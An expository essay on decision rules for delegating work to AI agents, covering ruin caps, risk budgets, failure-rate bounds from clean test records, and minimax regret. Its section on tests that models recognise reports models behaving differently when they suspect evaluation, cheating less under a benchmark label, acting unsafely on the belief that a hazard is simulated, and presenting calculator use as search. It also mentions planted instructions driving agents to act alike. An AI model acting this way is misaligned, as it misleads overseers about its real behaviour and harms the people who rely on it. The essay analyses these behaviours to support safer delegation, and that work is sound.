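Minimising this bound means maximising (m − d)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the expected result and disaster. Ding and Lu note in *How's the Performance of the Optimized Portfolios by Safety-First Rules* that this selects the same investments as the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return per unit of risk, if d is the benchmark.

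If the firm delegates 250 jobs in a year, its expected final wealth is $525,000, with a standard deviation of about $158,000. The bound on its chance of ruin is then 9.1%, while the true chance is 2.5%. The bound is cautious because it must hold for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

Assuming a normal distribution, or bell curve, causes the opposite error. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) describes this as the standard assumption in applying such rules. Here the assumption would put the chance of ruin at about 0.045%, some 55 times too low, because a bell curve cannot represent a loss that is both rare and enormous.

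### Capping the probability

Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, lets gains decide once the risk is low enough. The rule is to

maximise E(W), subject to P(W ≤ d) ≤ α,

where W is final wealth and α is the highest acceptable probability of disaster.

Suppose the firm worth $500,000 accepts at most a 1% chance of ruin in a year. The chance of at least one failure reaches 1% at about 100 jobs, so the firm can delegate 100 jobs instead of 250. Its saving in a year without a failure falls from $50,000 to $20,000, and its expected gain falls from $25,000 to $10,000. In return, its chance of ruin falls by about 1.5 percentage points. If the firm used Chebyshev's bound to check the 1% limit, it would have to stop at 25 jobs.

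The firm worth $2 million can survive one failure. If two failures in a year count as ruin, the same cap allows it to delegate almost 1,500 jobs, as long as failures are independent. If failures always came in pairs, it could delegate only 200.

In 1963 Shinji Kataoka proposed a variant that fixes α and maximises a wealth floor, provided the principal's chance of ending at or below that floor is no more than α. With α at 1%, this rule also stops the smaller firm at 100 jobs.

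### Giving survival strict priority

A stricter kind of rule, called lexical, ranks options by their chances of survival and considers gains only when those chances are equal. Kirk's rule, which compares survival period by period, is lexical.

The usual objection to giving the avoidance of ruin lexical priority is that it forbids almost every useful act, since even a tiny added chance of ruin outweighs any gain. The rule sets no limit on how much to give up to avoid ruin. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, show that expected utility does put a ceiling on the share of utility worth giving up to avoid a catastrophe, and that the ceiling falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability.

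Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, answers the objection by giving safety priority only up to a level that is safe enough. Each option receives a safety score

V = 1 − max(α, F),

where F is its probability of falling below the disaster level and α is the acceptable risk. Every option with a risk of α or less has the same score, so expected profit decides between them. With α at 1%, the firm again delegates 100 jobs.

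When no option is safe enough, Telser's rule has no solution, but Roumasset's selects the least risky option. Suppose the firm must complete all 250 jobs and people fail twice as often as the agent. The chance of ruin is 4.9% with people and 2.5% with the agent, so no option meets a 1% cap. Roumasset's rule then selects the agent.

Roumasset developed the rule for poor farmers, whose disaster level is the income they need for household expenses and urgent debts. A family that has to sell its water buffalo may be unable to prepare the land and may lose the farm. In the case of fertiliser use on Philippine rice farms, Roumasset rejects economists' common assumption that fear of such losses keeps farmers from using modern methods, and points out that for a desperate farmer the traditional method can be the riskier one. Similarly, a firm that is already losing money may have a better chance of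 surviving if it delegates to AI.

The rule still changes abruptly at α. The 101st job raises the chance of ruin from just under 1% to just over it, so no saving could justify accepting that job. If every option is above α, the rule again gives strict priority to reducing the chance of ruin.

### How large is the loss?

A cap on the probability of disaster treats a loss just past the threshold the same as one a thousand times as large. Two measures from finance describe the size of losses. The 95% value at risk is the smallest amount for which the chance of losing more in a year is at most 5%. The 95% conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of years. The table applies both to the running example, counting only the $1 million losses, not the savings.

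| Jobs a year | Chance of at least one failure | 95% value at risk | 95% conditional value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | $0 | $200,000 |
| 250 | 2.5% | $0 | $500,000 |
| 512 | 4.99% | $0 | $1.02 million |
| 513 | 5.001% | $1 million | $1.03 million |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | $1 million | $1.10 million |

At 250 jobs, value at risk is zero because the chance of a loss is below 5%. If each failure cost $1 billion, value at risk would still be zero, but conditional value at risk would rise to $500 million.

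Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a way to calculate both measures together. If X is the loss, the 95% conditional value at risk is the lowest value of

η + E[max(X − η, 0)] / 0.05

over all possible amounts η, and the η that achieves it is the value at risk. For 250 jobs, η is zero and the expected loss is $25,000, which gives $25,000/0.05 = $500,000.

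Rockafellar and Uryasev's later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), covers losses that jump between separate values, as they do here. Only 2.5% of years have a failure, so the worst 5% must also include some years without one. Averaging every loss at or above the value at risk would instead include all years and give only $25,000.

A firm can also miss a danger if it calculates value at risk separately for each department. Suppose two departments each delegate 300 jobs a year. Each has a 3% chance of a failure and a value at risk of zero. Together they have a 5.8% chance of a failure and a value at risk of $1 million. Conditional value at risk does not have this fault. It is $600,000 for each department and about $1.04 million for the two combined, less than their $1.2 million sum.

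Neither measure replaces a cap on ruin for a small firm. If the firm worth $500,000 capped its conditional value at risk at its wealth, it could delegate all 250 jobs. But the worst 5% of years include both bankruptcies and years without any loss, and the years without loss lower the average without helping the firm in a year when it goes bankrupt. The measure is more useful to a very large company, which would survive every outcome in the table.

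### From caps to permissions

A cap on annual risk does not specify which actions an agent may take. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an agent may carry out without asking. Each action in the set must fit the request, rest on acceptable evidence, follow a permitted procedure and fall within the agent's authority. In their example, an agent rebooking a business trip may hold a domestic fare in the same cabin if it costs at most $200 more, but must refer any international change to a person.

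Whether an action meets these conditions is often uncertain. The envelope then includes the action only if

P(all four conditions hold) ≥ t(severity),

where the required confidence t never falls as severity rises. An agent might therefore need little confidence to draft an email and a great deal to delete a database.

Armesto and Kolb leave the function t open, but the earlier rules suggest values for it. If an action saves $200 but causes a loss L when the conditions do not hold, its expected value is positive only if confidence that they hold exceeds 1 − $200/L. This threshold is 98% for a loss of $10,000 and 99.98% for a loss of $1 million. The small firm's 1% annual cap, spread over 250 jobs, requires about 99.996% confidence on each job. These figures assume that an action that meets all four conditions is harmless, but an agent can stay within its authority and still cause a loss.

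Armesto and Kolb define the envelope but report no tests of it. They also propose a separate check on sequences of actions, because risk can accumulate and because steps that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. For example, a company may let someone draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment.

Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, makes the amount of authority adjustable. The delegation degree runs from 0, where the agent only makes a recommendation, to 1, where it acts without review. For each task, the system chooses an agent and a degree to minimise

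λ × safety loss + (1 − λ) × efficiency loss.

Safety loss is the expected share of unsafe decisions, efficiency loss is the loss from incomplete or poor work, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation. The probability of an unsafe decision must also not exceed a cap δ. In a planned medical test, for instance, a decision is unsafe if the treatment conflicts with a recorded drug allergy or the degree exceeds 0.7 for a severely ill patient.

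The cap resembles Telser's but applies to each decision. If the cap, δ, is 5%, as in one of Sun's examples, about a dozen of 250 decisions could be unsafe. If one unsafe decision could ruin the principal, δ would need to be far smaller.

Sun proves that a higher λ never makes the chosen policy less safe, but one of the proof's assumptions is nearly the same claim. Sun also concludes that the system will learn to raise λ as risk rises, which does not follow from the formula. The network that sets λ learns by minimising the same weighted sum, so it can improve its score by moving weight away from the larger loss, which may be the safety loss in a dangerous situation. The first version of the paper has no experimental results, only planned tests on intensive-care records, share prices and school exercises.

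### Risk budgets shared across tasks

A cap on the risk of each task does not limit the total risk. A firm can meet a cap of 1 in 10,000 on every task and still face more than a 1% chance of disaster over the year.

The best reply is a single risk budget shared by all tasks. The small firm's 1% annual cap equals 100 units, each a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin. Each job uses one unit if given to the current agent, or a fifth of a unit if given to a safer agent that fails once in 50,000 jobs. The firm could therefore give 40 jobs a year to the first agent and 300 to the second. Adding the probabilities is safe even when failures are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. However, the individual probabilities must be right, and a principal can seldom verify figures this small.

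The protection also depends on the period the budget covers. A 1% budget that renews every year allows an almost 10% chance of ruin over ten years. If the firm wants to keep the chance below 1% over its whole life, it can delegate only 100 jobs in total.

Budgets for losses are harder to manage than budgets for probabilities. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, test a loss budget by simulating 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company accepts at most $250,000 of irrecoverable exposure a day across all agents. A price alert gives every agent a reason to buy at once. With only individual limits, the agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, and exposure reached 2.4 times that limit on average. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

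Before each order goes through, the shared budget counts a high estimate of the loss that would remain after any recovery against a limit. It blocks any order that would take the total over that limit. When the estimates were correct, the company stayed within its limit in every run, as the rule almost guarantees. But the budget allowed only 14% of the orders in the rush, and routine orders afterwards had to wait for it to renew.

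In the simulation, the agents broke the limit in 32% of runs when the charges were half what they should have been. In another test, the alert also reduced the average share of each order that the company could recover from 75% to 25%. The agents then broke the limit in 59% of runs while the accounts still showed them within budget. A circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once losses reach the limit, did not solve the problem either. When losses were observed late, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit because the orders had already gone through.

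Such bunching is plausible outside the simulation. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also examined records from a public test in which agents working on different tasks encounter the same planted instruction. On average, a given instruction led to the same external action in 84% of the runs.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that combines a budget with fixed substitutes for actions the budget cannot cover. The system sorts actions into seven classes and charges each risky one against the budget, which shrinks as the agent works. If the budget cannot cover deleting a table, the system records the proposal instead of carrying it out. It replaces a large payment with a draft for a person to approve.

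Chen applied the method to a database, a refund service and recorded retail and airline tasks, and then let three AI models propose actions on a live database. With a small reserve, none of the models caused a loss, but a small reserve also blocks most risky actions. The models differed in how often they proposed further actions after a refusal. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority varied 22-fold across the four settings, so a company cannot copy a budget from one setting to another. The method protects only against actions that pass through it, and a stray token like the one at PocketOS could let an agent bypass it.

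Risk budgets can also work within a single job. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) use one budget for rare, damaging outcomes across all the steps of a workflow. They report better results than eleven other defences on three benchmarks.

### Who chooses the cap?

Telser's rule gives no basis for setting the cap at 1% rather than 0.1% or 3%. Borch, in *The Utility Concept Applied to the Theory of Insurance*, quotes Guldberg, who had written more than 50 years earlier that the acceptable probability of ruin depends on subjective judgement or outside conditions. Outside conditions determine the limit for some principals, such as those whose lender or regulator sets it. AI developers set some thresholds for themselves in their safety frameworks.

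A principal without an outside limit can follow Arzac's advice to work out the best result for every possible cap before choosing one. It can also put a price on ruin and maximise

E(W) − K × P(ruin),

where K is the penalty for ruin beyond the money lost. K can include the value of the firm's lost future profits. The choice of K is still a judgement, but the firm can estimate part of it from its accounts and compare it with what it pays to avoid other risks.

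In the running example, this gives an all-or-nothing answer. If the firm stops at its first failure, each additional job raises the expected gain and the chance of ruin in the same ratio, $100 for every 1-in-10,000 chance. The firm should therefore delegate all 250 jobs if K is below $1 million and none if K is above it. Delegating 100 jobs is a best choice only if K is exactly $1 million, when every other number is equally good. Arzac likewise constructs an investment example in which one of the capped solutions is never the best choice, whatever the penalty.

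A cap between the extremes makes more sense when jobs differ in value. With K at $2 million, a job with the same risk is worth delegating if it saves more than 0.0001 × ($1 million + $2 million) = $300. If 100 of the year's jobs save more than that, a 1% cap leads to the right choice, provided the firm delegates those 100 jobs.

Penalizing ruin can encourage a firm that has already fallen below its survival level to gamble. The firm incurs the penalty unless it recovers, so even a gamble with no expected profit can be attractive if it offers a chance of recovery.

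### Caps and the independence axiom

Arzac also points out that a fixed cap on the chance of disaster violates two axioms of expected utility. It violates continuity because no gain can make up for exceeding the cap, even slightly. It violates independence because adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options can reverse the choice between them.

Suppose the small firm can sign a contract for either 100 or 250 jobs. Its 1% cap on the chance of ruin forces it to choose 100, because 250 jobs carry a 2.5% chance. Now suppose there is a 75% chance that the vendor will cancel whichever contract the firm signs, in which case the firm delegates nothing. The chance of ruin falls to about 0.25% for the smaller contract and 0.6% for the larger. Both meet the cap, so the firm signs the larger one for its higher expected gain. If the vendor then confirms the contract, the chance of ruin returns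 to 2.5%, and the firm would pay to reduce the number of jobs to 100.

A penalty for ruin avoids the reversal, because the chance of cancellation reduces the expected gain and the expected penalty in the same proportion. A firm that prefers a cap can apply it to the chance of ruin if the contract goes ahead, and would then choose 100 jobs both times. If the cap applied to the overall chance of ruin, a manager could make almost any contract acceptable by adding a large enough chance of cancellation.

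The axioms also concern a single decision-maker's preferences, whereas a board may impose a cap to control someone else. The board can easily check whether a manager delegated more than 100 jobs, but it would find it much harder to check whether the manager used the right value of K.

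## What if the probability of disaster is unknown?

A cap on the chance of ruin is only as reliable as the estimate of that chance, which usually comes from tests and past jobs that may contain no failures.

### What a clean record can show

An agent with failure rate p gets through n independent jobs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a record, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

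p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The table applies the rule to the running example.

| Jobs without a failure | 95% upper bound on p | Expected value of a job at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 84 | −$11,700 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | −$2,800 |
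| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | −$1,200 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | about zero |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |

A firm that delegates 250 jobs a year would need 120 years to collect the last of these records. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of safety tests for AI models, the largest with 2,100 questions. Kaur concludes that such tests are large enough for harms that occur about once in 100 tries, but far too small for rare ones.

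An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 jobs without a failure. An agent ten times safer would pass that test 74% of the time. If an agent fails once during the test, the principal needs about 47,000 jobs in total to support the same bound on the failure rate. A shorter test is easier to pass but gives weaker evidence of safety. Kaur calculates that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 36.8% chance of completing 10,000 trials without a failure.

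A vendor with 1,000 customers could collect 30,000 jobs in about six weeks, but the bound holds only if the jobs are independent and resemble future work. Test questions often come from a few templates, so their results tend to agree. With 25 questions per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's rough correction makes 30,000 questions equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones, which raises the bound to about 1 in 2,900.

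It is harder to correct for differences between the tests and the real work. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of real user queries. Without some reason to think that the tests represent the work, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on how often the AI will fail when doing that work. A test of the PocketOS agent would have been informative only if it had included a stray token that could delete production data.

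Testers can learn more from each trial by actively searching for failures. In Kaur's illustrative case, a red-team campaign, an organised attempt to provoke harmful behaviour, succeeds against 90% of flawed models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing divides the odds of a flaw by nine. If the chance of a flaw starts at 50%, one clean campaign lowers it to 10%, and a second, independent one lowers it to 1.2%. The testers would have to measure the 90% success rate on a model known to be flawed, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never report such a figure. They would also have to count the whole campaign as one trial, even if it involved a hundred attempts.

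### Tests that models recognise

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it will behave worse at work than its test results suggest.

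In an extreme case, a model might recognise 96% of its test jobs and never fail on those, but never suspect a test during real work. Only 1,200 of 30,000 clean jobs would then be informative, and the upper bound would be 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, each job in the running example has an expected loss of $2,300. The true effect is probably smaller, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

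The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative.

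*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others, but found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode the model suspected a simulated test, reasoned that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it despite the hazard. Suspicion can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in real use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect.

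More realistic tests reduce the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) first asked an OpenAI model to tell tests from real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of runs from each kind of traditional test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. They then took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. The new model showed about as little awareness of testing in these simulations as in real use.

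Most of the resulting forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. That accuracy is useful for common failures, but in the running example a rate five times the forecast turns the expected gain into an expected loss of $300 a job. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in forecasting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million.

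### Choosing without probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret don't require an estimate of the probability of disaster. Suppose a firm must choose how to handle a year's work without knowing whether an agent is reliable or has a hidden flaw. The payoffs below are invented and in thousands of dollars.

| Option | Agent reliable | Agent flawed | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
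| Full delegation | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewed delegation | 60 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Keep the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin selects the option with the highest worst-case payoff, which is keeping the task. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. Review earns 40 less than full delegation if the agent is reliable and 50 less than keeping the task if the agent is flawed, so its largest regret is 50. The other options have larger maximum regrets, so minimax regret selects review.

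Calculating expected value requires the probability of a flaw, r. Full delegation is worth 100 − 1,100r, review is worth 60 − 110r, and keeping the task is worth 0. Full delegation is therefore best if r is below about 4%, review if r is between 4% and 55%, and keeping the task if r is above that. A firm that cannot estimate r precisely may still know which range r falls in, and then it does not need a rule for complete ignorance.

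Maximin ignores gains. If full delegation to a reliable agent paid 2,000 instead of 100, the maximin choice would still be to keep the task. The minimax regret choice would switch to full delegation, because review would then forgo up to 1,940, while full delegation could lose only 1,000.

### Wald, Savage and the use of evidence

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case approach, most fully in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He treated a choice made in ignorance as a game against nature, and studied procedures that minimize the largest expected loss. If loss is defined as the negative of payoff, this is maximin.

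In a 1951 review, *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, Leonard Savage objected that Wald's rule can be too pessimistic for statistics, because it can lead someone to ignore any amount of data. He proposed measuring each action's loss relative to the best action in each state of the world, which turns Wald's rule into minimax regret.

The red-team campaigns illustrate the objection. Suppose the firm can run two of them for free and delegates fully only if both are clean, keeping the task otherwise. A reliable agent passes both with probability 0.81, so the expected payoff is 81. A flawed agent passes both with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is −10. A firm following maximin would reject this plan and make no use of the tests, even though they are free and fairly accurate, because keeping the task regardless guarantees 0.

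The same plan has an expected regret of 19 if the agent is reliable and 10 if it is flawed. Its largest regret is therefore 19, compared with 50 for reviewing the agent without testing it. Minimax regret gives the firm a reason to test if the 90% and 10% success rates are right.

### A fourth option

Minimax regret also has a weakness. Suppose the vendor offers another option, which is to let the agent trade with the firm's cash reserves. The payoff is 1,200 if the agent is reliable and −5,000 if it is flawed.

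| Option | Regret if reliable | Regret if flawed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Reviewed delegation | 1,140 | 50 | 1,140 |
| Keep the task | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Delegation with trading | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Neither maximin nor minimax regret selects the new option, and expected value selects it only if r is below about 19%. Adding it still changes the minimax-regret choice from review to full delegation. Every other option now has a large regret if the agent is reliable, so the 40 that review loses relative to full delegation in that case matters more under this rule than the 950 it saves if the agent is flawed.

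The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection to minimax regret in 1954. Most theories of rational choice require that adding an option not reverse the ranking of two others. Expected value meets this condition. If letting the agent trade became an option, the firm might choose it, but the new option would never make the firm switch from review to full delegation. A vendor that knew a customer used minimax regret could sell full delegation by adding an extravagant package to the price list.

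One defence is that regret measures missed opportunities, so new opportunities should affect it. This defence is persuasive if the firm might have taken the offer, but less so if its board would never allow an agent to trade with its reserves.

The economist Charles Manski defends the rule differently in *Actualist Rationality* (2011). He argues that a decision-maker needs to choose reasonably from the options it actually faces, and need not be consistent across sets of options it will never see. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but someone who controls which options the firm sees could still manipulate its choice. The firm can first remove any option that breaks a safety-first cap, but the result then depends on where it sets the cap.

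Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) suggests another use, as a compromise within a group. One director on a board might be certain that the agent is reliable, and another that it is flawed. With the original three options, the first director thinks review gives up 40 and the second thinks it gives up 50, so neither has a large complaint. Once trading is available as a fourth option, the first director thinks review gives up 1,140. On this reading the fourth option is relevant, because the first director would choose it.

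### Dividing the work

Manski has applied minimax regret mainly to public policy, especially the choice of medical treatments when studies do not establish which works best. In one of his examples, an invented fatal disease has two possible treatments. One cures everyone and the other cures nobody, but the authorities do not know which is which. If everyone receives the same treatment, either all survive or all die. Under minimax regret, the authorities give each treatment to half the population, which guarantees that half survive.

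A firm can divide its jobs in the same way. Without the option of review, delegating a share δ of the jobs has a regret of 100(1 − δ) if the agent is reliable and 1,000δ if it is flawed. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at δ = 1/11, so the firm should delegate about 9% of the jobs. If review is available, the firm should delegate about 91% of the jobs with review and keep the rest, which lowers the largest regret from 50 to about 45. These figures assume that payoffs rise in proportion to the number of jobs.

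By contrast, an expected-value rule puts every job in the same category unless the options tie. Dividing the work also produces evidence about both methods, which makes dividing it more valuable if the firm can change its decision later.

Manski and Aleksey Tetenov have also proposed sizing clinical trials by how much regret could remain afterwards, instead of by statistical significance. A firm testing an agent could similarly stop when the largest remaining regret is small enough to accept. If review keeps the possible loss low, that may happen long before 30,000 clean jobs.

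AI researchers use the rule in training. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis and colleagues had one program design mazes for two agents to solve. They rewarded the designer for the difference between the agents' results, an estimate of the weaker agent's regret. A designer rewarded only for making an agent fail could produce impossible mazes, from which the agent would learn nothing, much as a maximin principal learns nothing from tests. Dennis and colleagues used regret to choose an agent's training mazes, which is a different decision from whether to delegate a firm's work to it.

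### Precaution against catastrophe

The precautionary principle is the best-known policy for acting before the probabilities are clear. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. By the rule of three, an AI vendor would need about 30,000 representative jobs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and no number of jobs would prove that it is zero.

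The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because inaction carries risks too. A firm that demands proof that an AI agent is safe should demand the same proof for its employees. Taleb and colleagues largely avoid this objection by limiting their principle to harms that could spread across the world.

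In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) and later work, Sunstein defends a narrower principle, which is to remove the worst case when its probability is truly unknown, it would be catastrophic, and avoiding it would not require giving up too much. He rejects maximin as a general rule for regulators because they often know something about the probabilities and because avoiding one danger can create another.

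For a firm worth $500,000, the possible $1 million loss from full delegation is ruinous, while the $50,000 loss from review is not. If the firm followed Sunstein's conditions, it would rule out full delegation and compare the other two options in the ordinary way. It would then choose review unless it thought a flaw more likely than not. If it followed pure maximin, it would give up the gain from review to avoid a loss it could afford.

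### Between the worst case and the best estimate

Many people prefer known risks to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. The standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they give black a probability below one third. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they give black a probability above one third, so no single estimate fits both choices.

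*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three assets, two of them with unknown chances of paying out. On average, the participants were only mildly averse to ambiguity. A model of ambiguity aversion was the better fit for about 43% of them, and a model with fixed probabilities was the better fit for about 45%. These results describe how people choose, and do not settle whether a firm should pay extra for a known risk.

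A common model of the preference, maxmin expected utility, gives the decision-maker a range of plausible probabilities and values each option at its lowest expected utility within that range. Suppose tests and experience leave a firm confident only that the chance of a flaw, r, is between 1% and 30%. If utility is proportional to money, the lowest expected values are −230 for full delegation, 27 for review and 0 for keeping the task, so the firm chooses review. With a range from 0% to 100%, the rule becomes ordinary maximin.

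Ellsberg suggested giving some weight to a best estimate and the rest to the worst case. If c is the firm's confidence in its estimate, between 0 and 1, an option's score is

c × (expected value at the best estimate) + (1 − c) × (worst payoff).

If the best estimate of r is 2%, full delegation scores 78c − 1,000(1 − c) and review scores 57.8c − 50(1 − c). The firm should delegate fully only if c is above about 98%, use review if c is between 46% and 98%, and keep the task if c is lower.

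For these three options, the formula is equivalent to expected value with a higher chance of a flaw. At 90% confidence, r rises from 2% to 11.8%, because the remaining 10% of the weight goes entirely to the flawed case. Much of the apparent difference from expected value therefore disappears once the firm admits that its 2% may be too low. But a difference remains when the options have different worst cases. If delegation fails when the agent is flawed and human work fails when a key employee leaves, the formula adds weight to a different event for each option, and no single set of probabilities can reproduce that.

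The mixed rule also needs a limit on what counts as a worst case. With c at 99%, a loss of 1 million units would subtract 10,000 from the score of any option that allowed it, even if the firm had no evidence that it could happen.

### Acting on an upper bound for error

A firm may know an agent's reliability well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, so its error is largest in the middle of wide gaps.

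Average test scores can hide how often users land in those gaps. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so someone crossing it experiences an average span of 6.8 metres. If the gaps occur at random, a benchmark that tests each gap equally reports only half the average error that users encounter.

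If a user knew the error V(x) on each task x, they would delegate whenever it was no larger than a tolerated level q, which is lower when mistakes cost more. In practice the user has an estimate μ(x) and a measure s(x) of how uncertain that estimate is. Gans's conservative rule delegates only if

μ(x) + √β × s(x) ≤ q,

where a higher β means more caution. The left side is an upper bound on the error, so the rule resembles maxmin expected utility applied one task at a time.

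Suppose q is 1 and β is 4. A familiar task with an estimated error of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has an upper bound of 0.8, so the user delegates it. A less familiar task with an estimated error of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.4 has an upper bound of 1.2, so the user keeps it, even though its estimated error is lower.

The rule suits errors that vary from job to job and show up in ordinary checks. It can understate the uncertainty about rare disasters, because Gans assumes that feedback differs from the true error only by bell-curve noise. Twenty good results could make s(x) small, but by the exact form of the rule of three, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. For rare disasters, a firm should instead use the bound from its count of clean jobs.

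Caution also limits what the user can learn. Gans proves that if feedback comes only from delegated tasks and is informative only about similar tasks, the user may never discover that the AI has improved at very different ones. In what Gans calls an abstention trap, a new model may handle the less familiar task perfectly, but a user who still relies on the old estimate never delegates it.

The proof assumes that new models are never worse on any task. If they can be worse, relying on old estimates is dangerous as well as wasteful, because a task that was safe to delegate may no longer be safe. Either way, the user needs new trials, including some on tasks the rule would refuse. These trials carry little risk only where the user could recover from a failure.

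## Can delegation be arranged so that failure is recoverable?

The rules for delegating to AI disagree mainly about irreversible losses. Suppose the firm worth $500,000 could arrange its work so that a failure costs $10,000 in repairs instead of an irrecoverable $1 million. Each job would then be worth about $199, whether the firm maximised expected money or expected log wealth, and its chance of ruin in a year would be practically zero. Even a maximin principal would delegate a year's 250 jobs if it were sure that no more than four would fail, because the $50,000 saved would cover the repairs. A principal should therefore find out how far it can make failures recoverable before choosing a decision rule.

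### Probability, severity and reach

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the debt they would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this formula to AI agents. (Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.) In their version,

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

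The probability of failure accumulates over the steps between checks, just as it does over many jobs. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. Reach is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that the action can affect.

In the running example, the $1 million loss might consist of 10,000 customer records worth $100 each. If the firm has a 95% chance of noticing a deletion in time and a 90% chance of then restoring the records, ψ is 0.855 and the expected harm per job falls from $100 to $14.50. The chance of ruin over 250 jobs falls from 2.5% to about 0.4%, which satisfies a 1% cap. Giving the agent access to only 1,000 records would help more, even without a backup. The expected harm would be $10 a job, and a failure would cost $100,000, which the firm could survive.

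Multiplying the separate averages of the three factors can badly understate the harm, because the factors tend to worsen together. At PocketOS, for example, one stray token exposed both the data and its backups. Nagaraj and Lee simulate a customer-service agent that comes under attack in 3% of sessions. An attack raises the chance of a harmful step from 0.4% to 18%, lowers ψ from 0.85 to 0.25 and multiplies reach by 2.5. The average loss is $1,775 a session, whereas multiplying the separate averages gives $838. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates from real agents.

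### When only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee compare three ways of reducing harm. Review catches harmful actions. Reversibility lets the principal undo them or limits how far their effects spread. Prevention makes some actions impossible, for instance by withholding a permission or sending irrevocable payments through a separate process the agent cannot operate.

Their main theorem concerns a principal that caps its conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst share s of cases. Let each irreversible catastrophe cost at least θ and happen with probability p. However much the principal spends on review and reversibility, its conditional value at risk is at least

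θ × min(1, p/s).

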